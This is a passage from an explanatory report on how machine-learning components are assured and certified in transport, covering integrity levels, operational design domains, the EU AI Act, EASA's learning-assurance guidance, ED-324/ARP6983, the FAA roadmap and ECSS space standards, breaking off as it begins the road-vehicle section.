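# Assurance of machine learning in aircraft, road vehicles, trains and spacecraft: reliability, explainability and confidentiality

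## What has to be shown about a learned component

Assurance of machine learning in transport means showing that a component that learned its behaviour from data is safe enough for its job in an aircraft, road vehicle, train or spacecraft. All four sectors had procedures for approving safety-critical equipment long before machine learning. Engineers write down what a function must do, work out what happens if it fails, build it as rigorously as the possible harm requires, and give the evidence to whoever must accept it. Neural networks, the models behind most modern image recognition, fit this procedure badly.

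As a result, machine learning has been used cautiously. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) reported that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, even in their entertainment systems. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train maker Alstom, reports that railways apply AI only where safety does not depend on it. Cars are the exception, since learned components already help steer and brake them on public roads.

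A camera at the front of a driverless train illustrates the difficulty of assuring a learned component. On most main lines, a driver watches the track for people, vehicles and fallen trees. Without a driver, equipment has to do this. The camera takes several images a second, and a trained network marks any obstacle in them and estimates its position. A conventional computer, which has the train's speed and location, then determines whether to brake. A camera used to detect vehicles on a runway would raise much the same questions.

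### Hazards, integrity levels and the safety case

Safety engineers begin with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a function could fail and the consequences of each failure. The obvious hazard here is a missed obstacle, which can end in a collision. A false alarm is also a hazard, because hard braking can throw standing passengers to the floor. Other hazards are a detection that comes too late for the train to stop and one that places the obstacle on the neighbouring track.

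The engineers then set a limit on how often each failure may occur. In civil aviation, as Luettig and colleagues describe, the safety assessment follows an industry guideline, ARP4761A, and sorts failure conditions into classes from "catastrophic" to "no safety effect". Each condition's severity determines its maximum probability per flight hour. For large passenger aircraft, official guidance limits the probability of a catastrophic failure, one that would kill many people and usually destroy the aircraft, to about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour.

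Railways express the same idea through safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level corresponds to a range of tolerable hazard rates, which are the acceptable rates of dangerous failure per hour and per function. The rates below come from Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, and the last column converts them into years of continuous running.

| Level | Tolerable hazard rate per hour | Average time between dangerous failures |
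|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | about 11,000 to 114,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | about 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | about 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 110 years |

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe SIL 4 as one failure in 100,000 years, which is right only at the strict end of the range. The time between failures is also much shorter across a whole fleet. Ten thousand trains each running 5,000 hours a year run 50 million hours in total, so even a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour would produce one dangerous failure in the fleet every two years.

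On the Copenhagen Metro, the interlocking (the logic that keeps trains off conflicting routes) and speed control are SIL 4 functions, while the doors are SIL 3. Aviation grades components by design assurance level (DAL), with A the strictest. The level depends on the harm a failure could cause. Luettig and colleagues studied a learned method for detecting devices connected to an aircraft's computers. The method would need level A if it served the emergency lighting and level D if it served the cabin lighting.

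Lefebvre Renard and colleagues place obstacle detection among the functions that need the higher levels, because lives depend on it, and they contrast the hazard rates with the 80–99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for. The gap is real, but the two figures are in different units, so one must be converted before they can be compared. Suppose that a dangerous obstacle appears once in 10,000 hours of running and that the detector misses one obstacle in a hundred. The train then meets undetected obstacles at a rate of 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is a SIL 1 figure. To get below 10⁻⁸ and into SIL 4, the detector would have to miss fewer than one in 10,000. The result depends heavily on how rare obstacles are, which can vary from one railway line to the next.

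"Miss" also has to be defined carefully, because the percentage of images a network gets right does not show whether its failures are brief or persistent. A network that fails on one image and recovers a tenth of a second later has probably done no harm, but one that fails on a certain kind of object may fail on every image of it until the train reaches it.

Measuring rates like these for hand-written software would take an impractical number of trials, so the integrity level instead determines how rigorously developers must work: how they write requirements, who reviews the design and how thoroughly they test. The reasoning is that software does not wear out. Its faults are mistakes people made in designing and writing it, and disciplined work can find most of them. For a learned component, it is doubtful whether rigorous work can replace measurement in this way.

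Assurance is all of this planned work and the evidence it produces. Certification is the formal acceptance of that evidence by an authority or a body it recognises. In many sectors the developer presents the evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use. For the camera, the top claim might be that trains on a particular line, at up to 80 km/h, are no more likely to hit an obstacle than they are with a driver. The narrower claims supporting it might be that the detector finds an adult at 300 metres, the computer applies the brakes within a second, and the train slows down if the lens is dirty. Each claim needs its own tests, analyses or records, and the independent assessor looks for the one with the weakest support.

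Sectors differ in how binding their documents are and in when the regulator gets involved. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) distinguishes regulations, which are law and set essential requirements, from standards, which are voluntary agreements on detailed methods and tests. The US Federal Aviation Administration generally gets involved early in the development of a safety system, while the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, more often does so near the end. The report calls for a shift in mindset from investigating safety after accidents to having manufacturers show that a system is sufficiently safe before it goes into broad use.

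### How a trained network differs from code

The existing standards were written for systems such as the computer that applies the brakes. One of its requirements might be to command emergency braking whenever an obstacle lies within the stopping distance. A designer turns this requirement into a module, a programmer writes the module in a few lines of code, and a tester tries distances just inside and just outside the limit. Reviewers check that every requirement has code and a test, and that every line of code traces back to a requirement. They also measure code coverage, the share of the code that the tests have executed. Code that no test has executed suggests that a test is missing or that the code does something nobody asked for. In aviation, the standard for this work is DO-178C, and its counterpart for complex hardware is DO-254.

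The detector has no lines of this kind. A neural network is a long formula, f(x; θ), in which x is the image as an array of numbers and θ stands for the weights, often millions of adjustable numbers. The formula multiplies, adds and applies a simple non-linear function, layer after layer, until it yields an output such as a score for "obstacle" in each part of the picture. At the start the weights are random and the output is useless. Engineers then collect images x₁ to x_N, and people label each with the right answer y. The engineers also choose a loss ℓ, a number that grows as the output departs from the label. Training searches for the weights that make the average loss small:

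minimise over θ: (1/N) · Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

At each step of the search, the computer takes a batch of images, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and moves every weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this many thousands of times. No engineer picks the individual weights, and a single weight usually has no meaning that a reviewer could check against a requirement.

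Engineers divide their images by purpose. The EU's AI Act, reproduced with its latest changes in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines training data as the data used to fit the learnable parameters. Validation data are used to tune the remaining settings and the learning process, and testing data are used to evaluate the system independently before it reaches the market. The term "validation" can mislead safety engineers, who use it to mean checking that the requirements themselves are the right ones.

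Tracing a requirement through to a test fails at the first step, because a requirement such as "detect a person on the track" cannot be broken down into conditions on pixels that a programmer could write. The labelled images have to supply the detail. If none of them shows a child in a dark coat at dusk, the requirement in effect has a gap, even though it looks complete on paper. Luettig and colleagues list this use of data to specify behaviour among the reasons why aerospace standards do not apply directly to learned components, along with the uncertainty of the models and the limits of checking a system by inspecting its internals.

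Code coverage also loses its meaning for a neural network. The code that runs a network is a small set of multiplications and additions, so a tester could reach nearly full coverage with a single photograph and still not know what the network does with the next one. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues cite ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and functional safety, which treats code coverage metrics as inapplicable to AI for similar reasons.

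Inputs unlike anything in the training data are another problem. A well-written program checks that a value is in its permitted range and raises an error if it isn't. A network computes an output for any image of the right size, unless engineers add a safeguard around it. If no training image contained an overturned trailer, the network may output "track clear" with a high score for an image of one, and the computer that controls the brakes can't distinguish that output from a correct "track clear".

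Standards bodies are already aware of these issues. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed whether aerospace software, hardware and system standards were compatible with typical machine learning development, and outlined what a new standard would need. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has since drawn up objectives for the data, the training and the trained model, which it calls learning assurance. But the National Academies committee concluded in 2025 that the field needs new standards, regulations and testing methods.

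The problem is also worse for some applications than for others. Luettig and colleagues reviewed 70 articles on AI in aerospace and plotted the applications by the criticality of the function and the complexity of the method. The applicant has to produce more evidence for a more critical function, and a more complex method makes that evidence harder to produce. A cluster of computer vision applications scored high on both, so a camera that looks for obstacles, for example, is likely to be hard to certify. They see applications with complex methods but low criticality as a place for engineers to try out ways of assuring AI before applying them to more critical functions.

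### The operational design domain

Nobody can show that a detector works on every conceivable image, so the claim has to be limited. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. The idea comes mainly from automated driving, and Lefebvre Renard and colleagues take their railway definition from a 2025 German specification, DIN DKE SPEC 99004. They use an example from Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI, of a model that detects weld defects in photographs. Experts on the process set acceptable limits for image brightness, image rotation (between −30° and +30°) and displacement of the piece (up to 5 millimetres).

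The ODD for a train camera would be longer. It would specify the lines, the speeds, the amount of daylight, the amount of rain or snow, and whether tunnels are included. Engineers use the ODD to decide which images to collect, and testers use it to decide what to sample. It also limits what the safety case has to claim and gives the operator a rule for when the train must slow down or hand over to a person. Applying that rule requires equipment that can detect when conditions have left the ODD.

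An ODD is written in human terms, such as rain, dusk or speed, but the network receives pixels. A scene can therefore satisfy every stated condition and still look like nothing in the training data, as the overturned trailer would on a clear afternoon. Staying inside the ODD is necessary for the safety claim but not sufficient. ODDs also become outdated, because the images in service drift away from those used in training as vegetation grows, cameras yellow and operators repaint trains. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues consider it feasible to detect this drift. They see responding to it as harder, because if the model needs retraining, the ODD needs change management too, which is slow and expensive.

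Three properties of a learned component matter most. Reliability means the camera detects obstacles throughout its ODD as dependably as the hazard analysis requires, including when dirt, glare or an attacker disturbs the image. Explainability means the system can present the important factors behind a result in a form people understand, so that an engineer can find out why the network classified a shadow as a person. Confidentiality means only authorised people can access the training footage, the weights and the safety documents, which is harder to ensure when an assessor asks to examine all three.

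### The EU AI Act and the transport sectors

The European Union now has a general law on AI as well as its sector rules. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, imposes duties on many kinds of "high-risk" systems. Its technical requirements, in Articles 8 to 15, cover risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For the most part, however, the Act does not directly bind the maker of an obstacle detector for trains.

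This is because the Act sorts products by the law that covers them. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by a law in Annex I and needs a third-party conformity assessment. Annex I lists these laws in two sections. For products under Section A, such as medical devices, the Act's requirements apply together with the product's own law. Section B of *Annex I* lists transport laws, including the directive on rail interoperability (point 17) and the regulation on motor vehicle approval (point 18). For high-risk systems in Section B products, Article 2(2) limits the Act to Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112, while Articles 57 to 59, on regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments), apply only once the sector's law has incorporated the Act's requirements.

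The train camera is thus classified as high-risk, but Articles 8 to 15 do not apply to it directly, and its maker still goes through the railway's own authorisation procedure. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues overlook this when they write that the high-risk category imposes stringent requirements on many railway applications. One transport use, safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, stays under the general procedure because it is in Annex III of the Act, a separate list of high-risk uses.

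Articles 102 to 109 of the Act amend the sector laws, including those on vehicles and rail. Article 108 amends the basic regulation on civil aviation, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139. According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 108 Amendments to Regulation (EU) 2018/1139*, when the European Commission adopts detailed rules on AI systems that are safety components, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account". This obligation falls on the Commission and takes effect only when the Commission writes new rules.

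*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, keeps this arrangement but adjusts it. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, and Articles 102 to 110 apply from the same day. It delays the high-risk classification of Annex I products by a year, to 2 August 2028. For aviation, it inserts the "taken into account" clause into seven further articles of the basic regulation, a change its preamble calls a technical correction. According to the preamble, the Commission must also respect the specific features of the sector and must not interfere with its existing conformity assessment and enforcement.

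The Omnibus also narrows the term "safety component". A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. Software used solely for convenience, performance optimisation or other non-safety purposes does not count, unless its failure would endanger people. An obstacle detector still qualifies. A network that only advises on saving traction energy probably does not, although its maker would have to show that bad advice cannot create a hazard.

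Article 60a may be the most practical new provision for developers. It lets member states permit real-world tests of high-risk AI in Section B products, outside sandboxes, to check conformity with Articles 8 to 15. The state must first adopt a framework and notify the Commission, and the developer must agree a test plan with the competent authority. A railway could run the camera on a working line under such a plan, as long as the tests also complied with railway law.

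It is unclear how soon the Act's requirements will reach trains and aircraft. According to the preamble of the European Union's Omnibus, the sector laws will incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course". For machinery, which the Omnibus moved from Section A to Section B, the Commission must adopt health and safety requirements that reflect the Act's, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The aviation clauses have no such date, and their wording, "taken into account", is looser than "reflected". A manufacturer who starts on an aircraft or train component today can use Articles 8 to 15 as a guide to what the sector rules may eventually contain, but cannot rely on complying with those articles to get approval.

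Space is absent from the scheme. *EU AI Act regulatory intersections*, Pliauskaite's chart for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists transport safety laws that connect with the Act for aviation, road and agricultural vehicles, and rail, but none for space. Article 6(1) therefore could not make a hazard-detection camera on a civil lunar lander high-risk through any law on that list. Article 2(3) entirely excludes from the Act components whose purpose is exclusively military, defence or national security, whether they are in spacecraft or aircraft. Requirements for a spacecraft's learned components come mainly from the standards that space agencies and their customers write into contracts.

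## Rules for aircraft and spacecraft

A public authority must approve an aircraft's design, including its software, before the aircraft carries passengers. No such authority certifies most spacecraft software, so the customer who ordered the spacecraft decides whether to accept it. Neither Europe nor the United States yet has a binding standard for learned components in either sector, but EASA has published a detailed list of the evidence it expects.

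### EASA's levels of AI

Besides the design assurance levels (DALs), EASA uses a scale for how much work a system takes over from people. EASA (2026) set out the four levels below in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. The traffic detector is a real product, and the other examples are illustrations.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: non-decisional information automation | Collects and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | A model that fills gaps in an archive of weather records |
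| 1: augmentation and assistance | Supports a person's perception, analysis or decision | A traffic detector that alerts a pilot to a nearby glider |
| 2: cooperation or collaboration | Decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it | Automatic taxiing, with pilots ready to take over |
| 3: advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | A delivery drone that avoids other aircraft by itself |

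The traffic detector is PilotEye, which the Swiss company Daedalean developed with the US avionics maker Avidyne. Up to four cameras feed a computer that looks for aircraft and other hazards, and the pilot decides what to do about them. The aviation journalist David Hughes reported that PilotEye counts as Level 1, and that Daedalean did not expect a Level 3 system for electric air taxis to be ready for certification until 2028.

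EASA's March 2024 guidance, Concept Paper Issue 02, separates Levels 1 and 2 by who carries out the action. At Level 1, the person makes every decision and performs every action. At Level 2, the system may choose and perform actions, but the person can override it and remains accountable. At Level 3, the system has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely (3A) or has no role (3B).

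A system with a low AI level can still be high-risk. A display that guides a pilot to the runway in fog is Level 1 because the pilot flies the aircraft, but an error in the displayed position could cause a crash. EASA therefore uses both the AI level and the assurance level to decide how much evidence an applicant must provide.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw the development of aircraft equipment as a V. The left side runs from requirements through design to code, and the right side consists of tests, each of which checks one level of the left. The V has no place for data or training, so EASA extends it into a W. The first dip produces a trained and tested model, and the second turns that model into software or hardware that runs on the aircraft. The existing standards still apply at the top of the W, where the learned component joins the rest of the system.

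For each step, Issue 02 lists what the applicant should show ("objectives") and ways of showing it that EASA expects to accept ("anticipated means of compliance"). An applicant might, for example, seek approval for a camera in an aircraft's nose that warns the pilots of a vehicle on the runway.

The applicant starts with a plan that covers every later step, then sets requirements for the "AI/ML constituent", EASA's term for the trained model plus the conventional parts that prepare its inputs and process its outputs. For the runway camera, one requirement might be to detect a van at 1,500 metres, and another might limit the number of false alarms. EASA also expects requirements for checking in flight that conditions are still within the operational design domain (ODD), for detecting inputs unlike the training data, and for recording data that investigators can use after an incident.

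EASA distinguishes the ODD of the learned component from the operational domain of the whole system. The ODD can be narrower. For example, if the camera's ODD ends at moderate rain and the aircraft lands in heavy rain, the pilots have to manage without the camera. Occasionally part of the ODD is wider, because training on a wider range can improve performance. The limits can also depend on each other. For example, the camera might cope with a low sun only when the runway is dry. The evidence for this step is the list of ODD parameters and their ranges, the data quality requirements, and a record that specialists have reviewed them.

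In the next step, data management, the applicant collects data that match the ODD, labels them by written rules, cleans them, and divides them into training, validation and test sets. EASA asks the applicant to trace each data set back to its sources and to make every operation in between reproducible. It also asks for evidence that the data are complete (they cover the whole ODD) and representative (conditions appear in the right proportions).

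To check completeness, engineers can divide the ODD into cells and count the images in each. This quickly becomes difficult, because six parameters with ten ranges each give a million cells and nobody can list every possible background behind the van. EASA accepts that the assessment usually takes extensive expert judgement, but for safety-related applications it requires a test set that shares no data point with the other two sets. The test set should ideally come from real data, with synthetic images as a supplement.

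Before training, the applicant documents the model's architecture, the loss function, the settings and the expected performance. It also has to confirm that the system cannot go on learning in service, because EASA does not accept such systems at this stage. Probably the hardest item is a bound on generalisation, a guarantee of how much worse the model could do in service than in development. Call the error rate in training E_in, the error rate in service E_out, and the gap between them G. The applicant has to state two small numbers, ε and δ, such that

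P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

In words, the probability that the gap stays below ε is greater than 1 − δ. Issue 02 gives one formula for such a bound, from statistical learning theory:

G < √{ [d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)] / N }

N is the number of training examples, and d, the VC dimension, measures how complicated a pattern the model family can fit. If d is one million, which is modest for an image network, N is ten million and δ is 0.01, the bound on the gap is 0.55. For a network with a 1% error rate in training, the formula guarantees only an error rate below 56% in service, which is useless for a safety case. Reducing the bound to one percentage point would take more than 120 billion images.

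EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data. Applicants can instead calculate a bound from test results. This bound does not depend on the model's complexity, but it requires a large test set as well as the training set. Either bound is valid only if the images in service come from the same distribution as the data used to calculate it.

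After training, the evidence consists of the training curves, the results on the validation data and a demonstration that the training process is reproducible. Engineers who shrink a network by removing weights or storing them less precisely have to show how this affects its behaviour.

The applicant then verifies the trained model on the test set and passes the measured performance to the safety assessment. Conventional software relies on rigorous development instead of such a measurement, but a learned component needs both the measurement and rigorous development.

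Engineers also have to check the model's stability. They can retrain it with some images replaced or mislabelled to see how much it changes, and they disturb the inputs of the finished model, for example by adding sensor noise. Robustness tests add adverse conditions such as snow and fog. If the model fails and the engineers correct the data or settings, the test set may no longer be independent, because they have used its results to improve the model. They may then have to collect a new test set.

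At this point the model is usually in the format of a training program that runs on a powerful computer, and it cannot yet be used in flight. In the implementation step, developers freeze the weights and convert the model to suit the aircraft's hardware, and they may simplify its arithmetic. EASA asks for a record of each conversion and evidence that none changed the model's behaviour beyond stated tolerances.

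The existing standards for software and hardware, DO-178C and DO-254, largely apply again from here, because running a fixed formula is an ordinary programming task. Graphics processors are an exception because their parallel calculations can interfere with one another in complex ways and vary in timing. EASA expects to need new guidance for them.

On the target hardware, the applicant reruns the test set, explains any difference from the earlier results, and repeats the stability and robustness tests. The applicant must also show that the conversion preserved the model's important properties, which EASA expects to require specific techniques such as formal verification.

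During integration, engineers test the learned component on its target platform and then inside its subsystem, with realistic connections to the sensors and other equipment. Testing with the actual camera might reveal, for example, that vibration causes a kind of blur missing from the training images.

The applicant must also check its own verification, a step EASA calls "verification of verification". The applicant confirms that the tests covered every requirement, that the test data covered the whole ODD and that the performance tests covered all pairs of ODD parameters. Testing pairs keeps the work manageable, because twenty parameters with five ranges each have about 95 trillion combinations but only 4,750 pairs of ranges. Pairwise tests could, however, miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as a low sun, a wet runway and a white van. Conventional system verification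 then completes the W-shaped process. The applicant also keeps the data sets and tools under the same version control as code, so that engineers can reconstruct the model years later.

EASA warns in Issue 02 that current technology may not be able to meet some of the objectives, and that following the guidance does not guarantee approval. Where an applicant cannot fully open the "black box", EASA expects it to reduce the remaining risk in other ways. Learning assurance is only part of the framework, which also has objectives for explainability, human factors and ethics. These cover, among other things, the risk that pilots lose skills they no longer practise.

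### From guidance to rules

Issue 02 is not law, but EASA can apply it to a particular project through a Certification Review Item, a document setting out how the agency will handle a special issue in that certification. An applicant therefore has some idea of what EASA will ask for, though with less certainty than a published rule would give.

EASA began the formal work under rulemaking task RMT.0742. The terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, tie the task to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. On 10 November 2025 the agency published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The NPA is an attempt to put the Act's requirements into aviation terms. According to EASA, it supports AI in the domains covered by Article 108, the Act's aviation clause, and provides a framework that other domains could use later.

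The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems at Levels 1 and 2, but does not connect these to existing rules, such as those for aircraft design or air traffic control. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to make that connection. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that comments on the first proposal had closed in March, but that EASA had not yet answered them or issued the second proposal. A maker of a traffic detector therefore knows the likely general requirements, but not exactly how they will fit into the rules for its aircraft.

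There is little public evidence of what industry thinks of the framework. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a single article in the aviation training press, presents it favourably, as a balance between innovation and safety that lets low-risk applications advance faster. Manufacturers with harder cases may think differently. EASA's answers to the consultation comments should give a better picture. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* notes that the agency invited both crewed and uncrewed aviation to respond. Their interests may differ, because drone makers have more reason to want rules for Level 3.

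One likely dispute is over how much evidence EASA will want for AI used only on the ground, such as software that helps engineers design or inspect an aircraft. According to EASA's conference paper, a tool may need no qualification if people or other tools fully and independently verify its results. If a safety-related activity relies on the results without such a check, the tool needs qualification in line with the risk.

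The guidance has meanwhile advanced further than the rules. EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 applications, and is the last Concept Paper planned under the agency's current AI roadmap.

These additions raise different problems. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error in an environment, usually a simulator, and receives a reward when an action turns out well. The evidence has to cover the scenarios, the simulator and the reward, because there are no labelled images to check. Symbolic AI draws conclusions from rules and facts that people can read. Issue 02 had already observed that some applicants were turning to such methods because of aviation's high safety standards. Level 3 raises the question of who is accountable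 when no person oversees a decision. EASA could set this question aside at Levels 1 and 2 because the human user remains accountable there.

### The industry standard: ED-324/ARP6983

Aviation authorities usually rely on industry standards for technical detail. For instance, both EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognise DO-178C as an acceptable way to develop software. Its counterpart for machine learning is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation equipment standards, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it.

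The standard has not been published yet. SAE International and EUROCAE's August 2025 presentation to an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target of June 2026, but the deliverables list in EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives 31 December 2026 and shows ED-324 as a draft. Worked use cases and other supporting information are due in June 2027. The delay is not surprising, since the first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments.

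The 2025 draft covers only supervised learning, in which people label the examples, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a later issue. The draft applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic systems, but leaves human factors and information security to separate work. Developers still carry out a conventional hazard analysis, and they cannot use the standard if the analysis gives a level above DAL C.

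Like EASA, the committee treats the model and the processing it needs as one unit for assurance. System-level requirements determine how well this unit must perform and how good its data must be. Once the model is in service, the committee regards it as software that is either correct and qualified or not. This makes learned components easier to fit into the existing standards. But a model can meet its performance requirement and still miss some vehicles, so "correct" here means its errors stay within an agreed limit.

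The draft and EASA's Issue 02 agree on DAL C for aircraft but differ on air traffic systems, which use separate scales. The draft extends to levels AL 3 and SWAL 2, which Issue 02 excludes for now. Unless one of the documents changes, a developer of air traffic software could follow the new standard fully and still have a component that EASA would not accept.

### The FAA, and what can be approved now

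The FAA published its Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance in 2024. It sets out principles for the agency's future work but, unlike EASA's guidance, has no detailed list of objectives. Its main distinction is between "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The FAA can assess each version of a learned system, much as it does with other software. A learning system could behave differently after approval, so it would need some form of continuing assurance.

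The roadmap also favours an incremental approach that starts with lower-risk uses, builds on experience and relies on industry standards where possible. It advises against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility for a system stays with the people who design and use it. EASA differs in emphasis, building its levels around "teaming" between humans and AI. The two agencies may still ask for similar evidence, since both must decide whether a system is safe for its intended use.

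The FAA has no airworthiness rule specifically for machine learning, so applicants must meet the general ones. Where the usual methods do not fit, the FAA can set out its position in an issue paper for that project and impose special conditions on a novel design feature that its regulations do not cover. This lets a project begin before a standard exists. But issue papers generally stay between the FAA and the applicant, so other companies learn little from them. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes both the FAA and EASA as still developing guidance.

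EASA has been more explicit about what it will accept. Under Issue 02, the limits are:

- supervised learning, up to DAL C
- unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, at DAL D only
- no component that keeps learning in service

In conventional design, an independent backup can sometimes justify a lower assurance level for the component it protects. EASA does not allow this for items inside a learned constituent, so applicants cannot use a backup to bring a DAL B item within the limit. EASA says it will revisit the restriction as experience grows.

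DAL C normally applies to functions whose failure would have "major" effects, such as a significant increase in the crew's workload. On large aircraft, such a failure must not occur more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. Functions whose failure could by itself cause a crash, such as automatic landing in fog, belong at DAL A. A learned component can therefore warn a pilot of traffic, but EASA will not yet let an airliner's safety depend on one during an automatic landing. This is partly because EASA does not yet know what evidence it would accept for some of the most demanding objectives at the higher levels.

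PilotEye is the clearest test of the present arrangements. In June 2025, AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) reported that Daedalean was seeking DAL C certification from EASA and the FAA for PilotEye and for a helicopter version, Ailumina Vista. Teams from both agencies had made several week-long visits and completed two of four audits. Normally, the first two audits examine the plans and the development work, and the last two examine verification and the final evidence, so the agencies had probably not yet reached the hardest questions about the network's measured performance.

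AIN reported that certification was expected by the end of 2025. That October, the US pilots' association AOPA described PilotEye as still undergoing certification with both agencies, and as an addition to existing ways of avoiding traffic. This supplementary role affects how much evidence is needed, because if PilotEye misses a glider, the pilot may still see it and other equipment may still give a warning. The risk grows if pilots come to rely on the detector and look out of the window less.

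Another early candidate is software that warns pilots when an aircraft may run off the end of the runway. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Thierry Dubois expected EASA's first AI approvals to be for this software, followed by traffic detection. Both uses fit the agency's cautious approach because the system gives a warning and the crew acts on it.

### Who accepts a spacecraft's software

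Governments license launches and satellites, but a licence mainly addresses danger to the public, damage to other people's property, and debris. It does not certify that a lander's camera will find a safe landing site. The customer, who loses the mission if the camera fails, usually has to judge that.

In a European Space Agency (ESA) project, ESA is the customer of a main contractor, which is the customer of its own suppliers. Each customer writes standards into the contract, examines the evidence at agreed reviews and decides whether to accept the product. Many of the standards come from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), in which ESA, national space agencies and industry take part. ECSS-E-ST-40C covers software engineering and ECSS-Q-ST-80C covers software product assurance. They grade software from category A, where a failure could have catastrophic consequences,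 to category D, and require more work for the more critical categories. Customers can tailor the standards by removing or changing requirements that do not suit a mission.

For example, the supplier of a learned hazard detector for an uncrewed lunar lander would present the detector's requirements and design at early reviews, and its test results at the qualification and acceptance reviews. If the detector could cause the loss of the lander, it would get a high criticality category, and the customer could also ask an independent team to verify the software. This procedure has no equivalent of EASA's general limit of DAL C, so the customer could agree to a learned component in a highly critical function if it found the evidence convincing or judged the risk worth taking.

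ECSS published a machine learning handbook, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, on 15 November 2024. It gives guidelines for building reliable machine learning functions and for verifying and validating them, and accounts for how their development differs from conventional software development. It also describes a "safety cage", in which conventional software keeps the learned component within safe limits.

The handbook is not binding. Even ECSS standards bind a supplier only when a contract includes them, and the handbook contains advice and explanation rather than formal requirements. If a contract names the handbook, a reviewer still cannot use it to show, item by item, that the supplier has failed to comply. A customer who wants to enforce the advice has to turn it into requirements, such as a minimum detection rate or a rule on the independence of the test data. Two customers may do this differently,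 so a supplier may have to prepare different evidence for the same detector.

ECSS plans a standard on the subject, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, which should reduce this variation by giving customers common requirements to put in their contracts. But it would apply only through individual contracts, and customers could still tailor it. Until ECSS publishes it and customers adopt it, the general software standards set the requirements for suppliers, and the handbook provides advice.

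NASA also accepts software for its own missions. Its software engineering requirements, NPR 7150.2, sort software into classes, with Class A for systems that carry people. Its independent verification and validation programme examines software for its most important missions. Both apply to software in general and were not designed for trained networks, so a project team has to work out what counts as good evidence for a learned component.

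### Where the two sectors differ

In both aviation and space, conventional standards can cover much of the code that runs a trained network, but standards for the training and the data are still being developed. The evidence in EASA's W-shaped process would also make sense for a lunar lander, but some of it would be much harder to get.

The main obstacle is a lack of real data. Developers can film thousands of aircraft landings before anyone relies on the camera, but a lander may be the first spacecraft to photograph its landing site from low altitude. Its developers have to depend on synthetic images, images from other missions and tests over artificial terrain, so EASA's preference for real test data would be difficult to satisfy. Radiation can also corrupt a model's stored weights in flight, which is a more serious concern in space than at airliner altitudes.

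The sectors also differ in who bears the risk. Passengers cannot judge an aircraft's software, so an independent authority sets minimum requirements for everyone. The customer for an uncrewed spacecraft can read the evidence, weigh the chance of failure against the cost of more testing, and accept a risk that falls mostly on itself. This makes it easier to try learned components in space, but a successful mission would carry limited weight with an aviation authority, because one good landing is little evidence that a system meets a limit of less than one failure per 100,000 flight hours.

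## Rules for road vehicles and trains

Since 2024, carmakers have had an international specification for assuring the neural networks that help steer and brake their vehicles. Railways have no equivalent, and their European software standard advises against machine learning in any function with a safety integrity level (SIL). By law, carmakers in the United States certify their own cars, while a new train in Europe needs an authority's permission.

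### Faults, insufficient performance and AI

Carmakers use one standard for faulty parts and another for cases where every part works as designed but the system still makes a mistake. For example, a driverless taxi might hit a pedestrian because a faulty memory chip corrupted the camera image, or because the network failed to recognise a person behind a large umbrella.

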